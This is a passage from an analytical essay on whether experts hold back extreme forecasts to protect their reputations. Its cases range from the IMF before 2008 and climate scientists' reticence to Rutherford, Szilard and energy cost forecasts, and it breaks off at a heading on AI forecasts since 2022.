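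Some caution also existed before 1993. Hansen and colleagues cite Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Federal Reserve Bank, who thought that young presidents with careers to consider and families to support opposed the governors more gently. Those presidents were worried about the people in the room, who heard their remarks whether or not anyone published them. Comparing meetings before and after the discovery can't detect this kind of suppression, because it was present in both periods.

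### Candour and effort

The two cases seem to conflict on whether anonymity makes forecasters careless, since analysts became more accurate when their names were hidden, while committee members prepared more when they expected publication. The analysts still answered to their employers and their own clients, so they had reason to keep working hard. Committee members before 1993 had colleagues to impress but expected no outside readers. Iaryczower and colleagues doubt that effort mattered much even for the committee, because members have large staffs to study the economy for them.

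Research on ordinary investors is just as divided. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* reports that posts on a Chinese investment platform became more informative after it began verifying users' real names. *The Value of Social Media Anonymity* finds that share prices became less informative under China's real-name rules. Most of the users were not professional forecasters, but a rule that improves the average post could still silence a few people who know something important.

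The analysts were forecasting company earnings and the committee members were debating interest rates, where large surprises are uncommon and the results arrive fairly soon. Neither group was estimating the chance of a catastrophe or a technological breakthrough, for which the balance between candour and effort could be quite different. An expert who puts the chance of a pandemic at 10% may have more to lose by signing her name to that forecast than an analyst who is a few cents below the consensus. If she is anonymous, though, a careless answer of 10% may go undetected for decades, while an analyst's careless earnings forecast is exposed within months. Surveys that promise anonymity from the start can at least ask about such events directly.

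A committee can also try to get the benefits of both secrecy and exposure by publishing only part of what its members say. Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee came to debate freely on the first day of their meetings and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues favour this arrangement because members who know that the public will read their statements have a reason to prepare them well, but can still test half-formed ideas on each other the day before.

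## Testimony and documents from institutions that issue warnings

Few institutions keep transcripts like the Federal Reserve's, so researchers studying why other institutions failed to warn of a disaster mostly rely on what insiders say afterwards and on documents that inquiries collect. This evidence covers real catastrophes, which the studies of earnings and growth forecasts rarely do, but the witnesses often have an interest in how the failure is explained.

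### The IMF before the financial crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and is responsible for warning member governments about danger. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, it mostly reassured them, forecasting in April 2007 that "world growth will continue to be strong". The official account of what went wrong is *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, whose team worked separately from management.

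The evaluators focused on 2004 to 2007. They read internal and public documents, interviewed current and former staff, managers, board members and government officials, and held focus groups and workshops. They accepted a finding when independent sources agreed on it, and discarded unusual views unless they found further support. This rule keeps one aggrieved employee from swaying an inquiry, but it is awkward when the inquiry is about how an institution treated dissenters. The evaluators asked whether the IMF had noticed the growing risks and told anyone, and didn't blame it for failing to predict the crisis.

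Several senior IMF staff members felt that expressing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Staff also noticed that nobody was punished for a conventional assessment that turned out to be wrong, which is the incentive in Scharfstein and Stein's model. Those who worked on large countries expected managers to side with the government in any dispute. One said that "you're owned by these governments". In rare cases, governments asked the IMF to replace a member of a visiting team, but staff throughout the organisation knew about these requests.

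The available surveys give only partial evidence of how many IMF staff kept alarming forecasts to themselves. In October 2009, the IMF surveyed staff in one of the departments whose countries had suffered most, and just under half of the economists agreed that their ideas and opinions were "considered and listened to". In a separate survey about the IMF's research, most of the staff who responded said that their conclusions had to match the IMF's views. These answers show that staff had a motive for silence, but not how many had an alarming forecast to withhold.

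A better test is to compare the IMF's public statements with its private ones. Staff regularly briefed the Executive Board on the main risks to the world economy in confidential sessions, and the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that these briefings largely matched the public message. In July 2007, staff told the board that the global expansion would remain strong, and raised their growth forecast. But board members represent governments, so staff who were afraid of governments may have been cautious in these sessions too.

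IMF staff expressed more concern in internal comments. In the autumn of 2005, one department warned that the most damaging financial bubbles last long enough for institutions to start believing in a "new paradigm". The managers and most staff reviewers of the IMF's 2006 report on financial stability doubted its conclusion that financial innovation was making banks more resilient. The published message stayed optimistic. These comments are the best evidence in the evaluation that the IMF's public forecasts were less extreme than some of its experts' opinions, because they date from before the crisis.

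But these people did speak up, at least to colleagues, and the evaluators give more ordinary reasons why it had little effect. Reviewers' comments often arrived when a document was nearly finished. Departments shared little information and protected their own areas of responsibility. In 2006, a team of the IMF's financial experts outlined a possible systemic crisis, and nobody followed up.

The evaluators also thought that most staff sincerely believed the reassuring forecasts, which would mean these staff were not suppressing gloomier ones. IMF economists expected markets to discipline themselves, considered a crisis in a rich country unlikely, and used models that barely included banks. Staff and managers who dealt with the United States, where the crisis began, reported no overt pressure to change their message.

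The IMF kept some warnings private to avoid setting off a crisis, a motive that has little to do with anyone's reputation. Almost all the government officials whom the evaluators interviewed thought this caution was necessary. The IMF therefore delivered some sensitive messages orally, and a few of the officials who received them admitted that they couldn't remember what they had been told.

### The staff's reply

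The IMF (2011) broadly endorsed the recommendations, and its managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, noted that the Fund had already admitted failing to warn early or pointedly enough. In their formal response, however, IMF staff objected to the diagnosis of groupthink, which they called "as much a description as an explanation". They said they had arguably considered contrarian views, weighed them against the much larger body of mainstream evidence, and reached the wrong conclusion. They also noted that the vast majority of financial experts elsewhere had missed the crisis.

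Few hedge fund managers foresaw the crash, though one who did could have made a fortune and had no need to please the IMF's shareholders. This is a serious problem for any explanation that relies on the IMF's internal culture. The IMF staff who made this argument were defending their own record, but the argument doesn't depend on their honesty.

They also resisted the advice to err more often on the side of emphasising risks, because it would produce more false alarms. To use invented numbers, suppose a crisis strikes a country in 4% of years, and the IMF issues warnings before 80% of crises but also before 10% of quiet years. Over a century the country would receive roughly three correct warnings and ten false ones. Government officials had already complained of a "laundry list of warnings" without probabilities or priorities. Such a list protects the institution much as the word "possible"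 protects a forecaster, because almost any disaster will be on it.

### Rajan's warning

The IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, did issue a public warning. In August 2005, he told a Federal Reserve conference at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that financial innovation might have made the world riskier. He argued that financiers had growing incentives to take risks and that a loss of confidence could stop banks lending to one another. He said that "we should be prepared for the low probability but highly costly downturn", but he didn't predict that this would happen.

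The conference was largely a tribute to Alan Greenspan, and the audience was unreceptive. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, politely called the paper interesting and stimulating, then set out Greenspan's belief that private interest and new technology, in a stable economy, advance the general welfare. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, was blunter and called the paper's basic premise largely misguided.

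The IMF, Rajan's own institution, put the speech on its website but did not act on it. When the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office asked why, the most common answer was that staff had considered his scenario improbable because they thought financial markets were inherently stable. Some respondents thought that other departments had resented his taking the lead on finance. Collins and Mandel's experiments suggested that an expert can state a modest probability of an extreme event without losing much credibility, but Rajan's experience suggests that the audience may ignore such a warning because the probability is low.

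Rajan's career hardly suffered for his candour, although people often cite him as someone who was punished for it. He returned to a professorship at the University of Chicago, and in 2013 he became governor of India's central bank. An IMF economist with a mortgage and no professorship to return to would have taken a bigger risk by giving the same speech. We would also be less likely to remember the speech if there had been no crisis.

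### Hansen and the John Mercer effect

Climate scientists have argued for decades about whether their profession understates danger. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007), the climate scientist James Hansen describes testifying in court that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. A lawyer for the car industry told him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations and emails with scientists in the field.

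In 1978, the glaciologist John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called this alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer. He also had the impression that researchers who played down the dangers found it easier to get funding. He called this suspected pattern the "John Mercer effect". By his account, after he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised parts of that paper.

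The funding decision is the most concrete item, but it has at least two possible explanations. The department may have punished Hansen for an alarming conclusion, or its reviewers may have thought the science was weak. Hansen admitted that these matters were subjective and that he couldn't see how to prove that reticence about ice sheets existed.

Hansen did have one piece of evidence from other people. After he told Congress in the late 1980s that greenhouse warming had begun, the journalist Richard Kerr reported from a scientific meeting in Amherst, Massachusetts. Participants told Kerr that most of those present would say in a secret ballot that the warming was "probably there". They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". These remarks, made at the time, come close to admitting suppression. But nobody held the ballot, and a scientist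 who privately thinks something is 65% likely can honestly decline to announce it as a fact.

Hansen's colleagues may also have been worried in private without sharing his numbers. To illustrate his fears, he calculated that if the ice sheets added 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that amount doubled every decade, the total would reach about 5 metres by the end of the century. He acknowledged that he couldn't prove the doubling time. A glaciologist who expected a rise of 1 metre would also have been worried, but would have had good reason not to endorse a figure of 5 metres.

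### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) turned this suspicion into a general hypothesis in *Climate change prediction*. They proposed that scientists tend to demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They supported the hypothesis with earlier comparisons of forecasts and outcomes, and with their own interviews from 2008 to 2011.

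In January 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of a chlorine compound over the Arctic, and in February they warned that a severe ozone hole could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a scientist at another government agency spoke of "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". The warning had been scientifically reasonable and conditional on the weather, so NASA appears to have been penalized for a sound forecast and then to have decided to say less.

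Some interviewees thought such episodes had made climate scientists more careful. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, discussed the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. He suggested that scientists' best guesses for many scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC assessments, thought each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He mentioned the attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report, as one reason for later caution.

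Shanklin's remark describes suppression exactly, since it contrasts what scientists believed with what they published. But it includes no names, dates or figures, so nobody can check whether the private guesses were higher than the published figures, or whether the people who signed off the report held them at the time.

The second case is the IPCC's 2007 forecast of sea level. Satellites had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models predicted, so the IPCC authors knew the models were unreliable. Brysse and colleagues describe four options. The authors could have used the models with warnings attached, combined several rough estimates, or presented their total as a probable lower bound. They chose the fourth option, which was to assume that ice flow would stay roughly constant and state that they had left out rapid changes. This gave a rise of 18 to 59 cm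 by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to 2 metres.

Several of the authors told the interviewers that this was the best judgement possible at the time. Richard Alley, a lead author, said of the requests to extrapolate that "we don't know enough to give an answer". That is an honest position, and the omission was there in print for anyone who read the caveats. Many readers saw only the range, though, and Hansen complained that journalists reported it as a reduction in the threat. The format of the forecast had hidden the tail, whatever its authors believed. (Researchers have since asked ice-sheet experts for probabilities under formal procedures.)

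Brysse and colleagues name reputation as one cause, because a scientist who sounds dramatic may lose colleagues' trust. But they put more weight on scientific values such as restraint and dispassion. They cite geologists who resisted the theory that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, although no industry or political party cared either way. This example is evidence against fear as the whole explanation. A geologist whose training makes her doubt dramatic explanations will publish a cautious view because she holds it. The hypothesis covers both her and a colleague who is privately convinced but keeps quiet, and we can't distinguish the two using the record of forecasts.

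### How the forecasts turned out

If climate scientists consistently understated their forecasts, outcomes should consistently have been worse than predicted. Sea level did often rise faster than forecast. The IPCC's 2001 report projected a rise of less than 2 mm a year, while the measured rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 mm a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models in the 2007 report simulated.

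By contrast, the IPCC's temperature forecasts, the most prominent in climate science, show no sign of systematic understatement. Brysse and colleagues cite a 2008 comparison by Roger Pielke Jr., who found that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, had predicted too much warming and that its next three reports, taken together, were in line with observations. The first report's middle forecast of sea level was also too high.

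Several scientists reviewed a 2019 newspaper article by Eugene Linden in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*. Alexis Berg of Harvard wrote that warming had proceeded essentially as projected, and that only some of its effects, mainly on polar ice, had come faster than expected. He said the early forecasts missed these effects because scientists knew so little about the ice at the time. Lauren Simkins of the University of Virginia denied that the IPCC's projections were "intentionally underestimated" and said that researchers were still discovering important processes. These reviewers were defending their own profession, but anyone can check their main claim against temperature records.

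The quantities that scientists underestimated are mostly the ones they understood least. Ignorance alone would produce errors in both directions, so a run of underestimates needs further explanation. Reticence could explain it. So could modellers leaving out processes they can't yet represent, if several of those processes speed up the melting. Thawing permafrost, which releases greenhouse gases, was similarly missing from the IPCC's projections.

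Spratt and Dunlop (2018) argued in *What lies beneath* that the IPCC plays down the more extreme and damaging outcomes, and Spratt (2025) returned to the subject in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?*. Spratt cites both Hansen and Brysse and colleagues. Because later writers draw on the same few sources, the number of publications is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. Michael Oppenheimer, one of Brysse's co-authors, had criticised the IPCC's 2007 decision on sea level before their paper used it as an example.

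### Cautious intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have a rarer kind of record, with many forecasts and known outcomes. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) graded 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't, and their main fault was underconfidence. An underconfident analyst might give a 75% chance to events that happen 90% of the time. Analysts were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

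Accountability is one possible cause. Analysts know that managers and officials will question their judgements, and they may expect more trouble for overstating a conclusion than for understating it. Analysts were more cautious on important questions, which fits this explanation. But they may also have sincerely felt less sure when more was at stake, and Mandel and Barnes had no separate record of what the analysts believed.

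In any case, this sort of caution wouldn't hide a tail scenario, because probabilities that bunch towards 50% overstate the chance of unlikely events.

### Penalties for alarm and for reassurance

The best-known American penalty for a false alarm followed a swine flu outbreak in 1976. That February, a soldier died at Fort Dix, New Jersey, from a virus that experts feared was related to the 1918 pandemic virus. David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. He argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. In December the government stopped the programme after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Early in 1977, the new Carter administration removed Sencer.

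Sencer's removal would discourage any official considering raising an alarm. But besides giving a warning, he had promoted a huge vaccination programme that apparently harmed some healthy people, and his critics could object to the programme without objecting to the warning. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised the experts for being overconfident on thin evidence and for making no plan to reconsider if the virus failed to spread. An official who had said "perhaps one chance in ten" and proposed stockpiling the vaccine first would have been in a stronger position.

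In Italy, the heavier penalty was for reassuring the public. Small earthquakes had been shaking the town of L'Aquila for months when government advisers met there on 31 March 2009. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television reporter that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter, arguing that false reassurance had persuaded some residents to stay indoors. In 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that result in 2015.

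Italy convicted the scientists over what they had told the public before the earthquake, though headlines around the world reported that they were convicted for failing to predict it. Even with the tremors, a large earthquake was unlikely that week, so "unlikely, but we can't rule it out" would have been an accurate forecast. One of the scientists had said something very like that at the meeting.

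The authorities in L'Aquila had also punished alarm. Shortly before the earthquake they reported Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, for causing panic with predictions based on radon gas. Seismologists had good reason to reject his method. Still, anyone watching in March 2009 would have concluded that it was safer to reassure people than to alarm them. The convictions in October 2012 reversed this incentive. An inquiry could now single out an Italian seismologist for staying silent, which gave seismologists reason to exaggerate small risks.

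### Hindsight, selection and self-justification

Most of this testimony comes from people who already knew the outcome. An economist who felt uneasy about house prices in 2006 may remember in 2010 that she expected a crash. Hindsight also affects analysis. In 2009, IMF staff showed that a new method of detecting vulnerable economies would have flagged the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland using data available in 2006. But the IMF Independent Evaluation Office points out that the staff designed the method after seeing which economies collapsed.

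Inquiries also choose their cases by outcome. Suppose that on 200 occasions an expert thinks a disaster is 5% likely and keeps quiet. The disaster will happen about ten times. Ten inquiries will each discover a suppressed warning that was right, and nobody will investigate the other 190. A reader of the ten reports would conclude that suppressed warnings nearly always come true, although only one in twenty did. The inquiries would still be right that experts had kept quiet, but they would not show how often experts do so or how much of a burden it would be to hear all 200 warnings.

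Witnesses also have reputations to protect when they testify. "I saw it coming but couldn't say so" is less embarrassing than "I had no idea", and it is hard to disprove, so unflattering statements are often the most believable. A government official told the IMF's evaluators that "neither we nor the IMF staff exercised imagination". This admission reflects badly on the official and supports the view that most people honestly failed to see the danger.

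Documents written before an event avoid much of the hindsight that affects later testimony. The internal comments from 2005 and 2006 are better evidence about the IMF than anything its staff said in 2010, because the people who wrote them didn't know a crisis was coming. Under the access policy in force at the time of the evaluation, the IMF opens some of its papers after five years and others after 10 to 20. Historians should therefore now be able to read many of the papers from 2004 to 2006 and compare individual economists' memos with the IMF's published forecasts.

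## Technology forecasts before the current wave of AI

Historians already have private evidence about forecasts of atomic energy, of a kind that may soon be available for the IMF. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, publicly dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms. Nine years later, physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. From private remarks, a secret patent and later recollections, we know more about what Rutherford and his colleagues believed than about the beliefs of most experts who misjudged a new technology.

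### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Accounts differ on what Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science. In the *Times* report, reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he called hitting atoms with protons "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to atoms for power "was talking moonshine". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a more careful version, in which he limited the remark to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. Only a third account, in which he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever control atomic energy well enough to sell it, contains a forecast that failed.

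The remark was correct as a description of 1933. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms with protons in Rutherford's own laboratory. Each split released about 70 times the energy of the proton that caused it, so one proton in 70 had to hit a nucleus for the process to break even, but only about one in a billion did. Newspapers had nevertheless promised an end to manual labour, and Badash and colleagues think irritation with such stories probably provoked the speech.

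Rutherford had long doubted that atomic energy could be harnessed. In 1904 he wrote that people could get enormous energy from a little matter if they ever learned to control radioactive decay, but by 1914 he was telling American scientists that the prospect didn't look promising. A 1923 newspaper item, *THE POWER OF THE ATOM*, also reported that he doubted anyone could control the atom to that extent. He was just as dismissive in private. He told an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago on a planet this old, and that "I sleep quite soundly at nights".

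The historian John Jenkin, quoted by Backreaction, argues that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and adopted "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect. Rutherford had certainly thought about the danger by 1916, when he told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace. His remark to Smithells counts against Jenkin's view, but he seems to have made it more than a decade before the 1933 speech, and he may have changed his mind when James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford suppressed his forecast in the speech because he feared a war rather than damage to his reputation.

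Fear for his reputation is the least likely explanation for Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy, because eminent British scientists had been speculating about it for thirty years. Frederick Soddy, his former collaborator, wrote in 1903 that the earth was a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. Two presidents of the British Association raised the subject in their addresses. In 1922 Francis Aston told the same association that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. Soddy and Aston both won Nobel Prizes in the early 1920s. But these scientists were saying only that atomic energy might be harnessed one day, which committed them to very little.

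### Szilard's secret patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. As he later told the story, he was crossing a street when he thought of a way to get more energy out of atoms than he put in. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would set off two more reactions, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, the chain would involve about as many atoms as half a kilogram of uranium contains.

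Szilard didn't know which element would behave this way. He told the physicist Patrick Blackett, who replied that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and Zionist leader, tried to raise the £2,000 that Szilard wanted for testing the elements one by one, and couldn't. (These are Szilard's own recollections, from after events had proved him right.)

In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent and arranged for the British government to keep it secret. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the War Office refused his offer of the patent in October 1935, but the Admiralty accepted it a few months later. He had warned officials of "a small but real possibility" of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). The patent stayed secret until 1949.

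At least one physicist in the 1930s, Leo Szilard, kept an extreme forecast from the public, so a historian who read only what physicists published would not find it. But Szilard was trying to prevent a catastrophe. He freely told his forecast to the scientists whose opinion mattered most to his career, and he would have kept it from them if he had been protecting his reputation.

Szilard's reputation did suffer a little. Weart found that leading British physicists thought the scheme unworkable, suspected from the patent that Szilard wanted money, and found scientific secrecy alien. The historian Alex Wellerstein says in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that people took Szilard for "kind of a crank". Oxford still offered him a fellowship soon afterwards for his experiments with neutrons. The damage came partly from the patent and the secrecy, so we can't tell how much the forecast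 alone would have hurt his reputation.

The physicists had good reason to be unconvinced. Wellerstein explains on his blog, Restricted Data, that in the patent's main scheme, carbon and beryllium atoms kept each other reacting by exchanging neutrons. The scheme relied on a particle made of two neutrons, which nobody had observed. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but that reaction would absorb energy. An early draft named uranium and thorium as possible fuels, but Szilard cut the passage. Wellerstein concludes that a reader in 1934 or 1935 could reasonably have dismissed the patent.

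In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium, which gave Szilard a possible basis for a chain reaction. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi to keep further work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that their colleague Isidor Rabi then asked Fermi what he meant by calling a chain reaction a "remote possibility". Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that this was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

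Fermi called the possibility "remote", but he gave his estimate of 10% as soon as someone asked for a number, so he wasn't hiding it. Most people who heard only "remote" would have guessed a much lower number. Szilard said both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi's habit of playing down such possibilities would keep a 10% chance of disaster out of public discussion even in a profession where nobody feared a penalty.

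Szilard eventually got the secrecy he wanted. By the middle of 1940, physicists outside the dictatorships were withholding their most important results, including evidence that a bomb would need much less uranium than they had thought. As the experts grew more alarmed, the published record showed less of the danger.

### Failures of nerve and imagination

The writer Arthur C. Clarke used Rutherford as an example in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which divides bad predictions about technology into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, an expert has all the relevant facts but can't accept the conclusion they point to. In a failure of imagination, the expert doesn't allow for the possibility that a vital fact is still undiscovered. Clarke called Rutherford's mistake a failure of imagination, because nobody in 1933 knew about fission.

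His examples of lost nerve include Simon Newcomb, a distinguished American astronomer who argued in the early 1900s that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could produce a practical flying machine. Newcomb repeated the argument in a 1906 book, more than two years after the Wright brothers first flew.

Clarke used "nerve" to mean the ability to believe something, rather than courage in front of one's colleagues. Newcomb apparently meant what he wrote, since he published a sweeping claim under his own name when a man worried about his reputation could have said that flight looked difficult. Clarke's scheme has no category for experts who reach the right conclusion but keep quiet, so we can't use his examples to estimate how common such experts are.

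### The falling cost of energy

Energy cost forecasts are a better sample than famous quotations, because researchers collected many forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared predictions from expert surveys conducted between 2007 and 2016 with actual costs in 2019. They had usable data for six technologies, which CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists as nuclear power, solar panels, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser for making hydrogen.

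Meng and colleagues also made forecasts with four simple statistical models, using only data from before each forecast date. Some used Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Others used a version of Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year.

A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should miss the outcome one time in ten. The experts' ranges missed much more often than the models' did. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from one of the institutes involved, both methods underestimated how fast costs would fall, with medians that were too high for five of the six.

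Statistical models face no reputational penalties, and they also predicted costs that were too high, so the direction of the experts' error doesn't require a reputational explanation. Meng and colleagues suggest that new policies and changes in the market sped up progress across the energy sector, which would have surprised anyone relying on the past. This doesn't explain why the experts did worse than the models. Some experts may have shaded their forecasts, but overprecision would also produce narrow ranges. We can't treat the gap between experts and models as a measure of shading either, because the experts knew things about coming policies and designs that should have given them an advantage.

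Wind power provides a similar test. In a 2015 survey, experts gave a low-cost scenario and thought there was a 10% chance that costs would fall below it. By 2019 the average cost of onshore wind power had fallen 28–36% from its 2014 level, to well below the median expert's low-cost scenario. In a 2020 follow-up survey, the same researchers promised respondents that they wouldn't attribute answers to individuals. If the 2015 respondents had a similar promise, they had little reason to fear giving a lower number. Extrapolating the long-term trend in onshore costs would have done no better than the experts did.

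One researcher, Ajay Gambhir of Imperial College London, has described a reputational penalty. He told Quartz in 2021 that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs within ten years, although solar costs had already fallen that much in that time. But he did not name anyone who had privately expected such a fall and published a more modest forecast. He also blamed "trend extrapolation bias" and said that people find it hard to imagine a future very different from the past, both of which could lead experts to sincerely believe a forecast that is wrong.

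Experts seem to do better when the question is closer to what they know. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each one needed customising. They then used records of other technologies to convert the answers into a likely rate of cost reduction. When they checked the method against the history of solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs 83–100% of the time. Perhaps experts have useful knowledge but are bad at converting it into price forecasts. They may also risk less embarrassment by calling a solar panel simple than by predicting a very large fall in its price.

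The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, underestimated solar power year after year. The main scenario in its *World Energy Outlook* projected that the world would install panels at a roughly constant rate. Annual installations kept growing, so each new edition started from a higher rate and again projected little change. The 2010 edition projected about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide in 2024, a level the world reached around the start of 2015.

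Honest shrinkage doesn't produce errors in the same direction for a decade, so these numbers were flawed as forecasts. The IEA says they are scenarios, not forecasts. They show what would happen if governments carried out only the policies they had already adopted or announced, and governments kept adding more. That is a reasonable defence against a charge of dishonesty, but many readers used the scenarios as forecasts anyway. Other forecasters have also been slow to adjust. *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies in which many projections, especially for solar power and batteries, were still too pessimistic.

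### Promises that failed

Energy may be unusual. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues graded forecasts about many kinds of technology and found that predicted events were equally likely to happen earlier or later than forecast. If experts generally held back their boldest expectations, technologies should arrive early more often than late. However, the errors of timid and boastful experts could cancel out. The comparison may also leave out some of the most over-optimistic predictions, because an event that hasn't happened yet has no date to compare with the forecast.

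Fye and colleagues tested nine possible influences on accuracy, and only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

Many experts have predicted more technological progress than occurred. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. A panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, according to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). If "very likely" means at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were either badly overconfident or exaggerating.

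The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about thirty years longer. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1985 they were still far from that. Simon nevertheless won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975 and a Nobel Prize in 1978. He won both for other work, and the failed chess forecast evidently didn't prevent either award.

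Physicists were equally confident about fusion, the process that powers the sun. Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1955, predicted that scientists would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In 1958 Cockcroft, by then head of Britain's atomic research, said he was 90% certain that a British machine had achieved fusion. His scientists had to withdraw the claim within months. No fusion plant was supplying a power grid in 1975 or in 2025.

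Fusion laboratories need a great deal of public money, and physicists are more likely to get it by promising power within twenty years than within a hundred, which gives them a motive to exaggerate. But Bhabha may have believed his forecast. Its failure is not evidence that he exaggerated, just as Rutherford's mistake is not evidence that he suppressed a more extreme forecast.

### Forgotten forecasts

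People remember Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power because atomic power arrived. If it had proved impossible, he would have been right, and hardly anyone collects correct dismissals. Failed promises are memorable because the promised technology did not arrive.

Suppose experts assess 1,000 proposed technologies, dismissing 900 and predicting that the other 100 will arrive soon. If 2% of the dismissed technologies and half of the predicted ones arrive, the experts will have been right 932 times, with 18 mistaken dismissals and 50 failed predictions. A writer could fill a chapter with the mistaken dismissals to argue that experts are timid, or with the failed predictions to argue that they are boastful, but readers would not learn from either chapter that 98% of the dismissals were correct.

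In hindsight, people also pick out the correct parts of a single forecast and overlook the rest. Wellerstein points out that Szilard's patent looks visionary only if one leaves out everything in it that was wrong or confused. Szilard chose beryllium because an error in the published mass of helium made beryllium look unstable. If uranium did not release extra neutrons when it splits, the patent would be a curiosity about carbon and beryllium, and there would be no need to explain why scientists ignored it.

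### Accuracy and sincerity

A full record of forecasts avoids this selection and can show the size and direction of the errors, but not whether the experts were sincere, because a deliberately shaded forecast looks the same in the record as an honest mistake.

Suppressing an extreme forecast can even make an expert's record look better, so an accurate record does not prove that the expert was candid. A computer scientist in 1965 who privately agreed with Simon, but told reporters that the machines Simon predicted were at least fifty years away, would now seem much wiser than Simon.

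The record of past errors is of limited use to a planner who doesn't know what caused them. If costs have usually come in a third below the experts' median, she might lower the next median by a third. That would be right if the experts are still forecasting higher costs than they expect. If they were surprised and have learned from it, she would be correcting an error they had already corrected. The wind experts who answered the 2020 survey had clearly learned something, since they expected costs in 2050 to be about half what the 2015 respondents had predicted. But most of the change came from the lower starting point, as both groups expected costs to fall by roughly the same percentages.

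## Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

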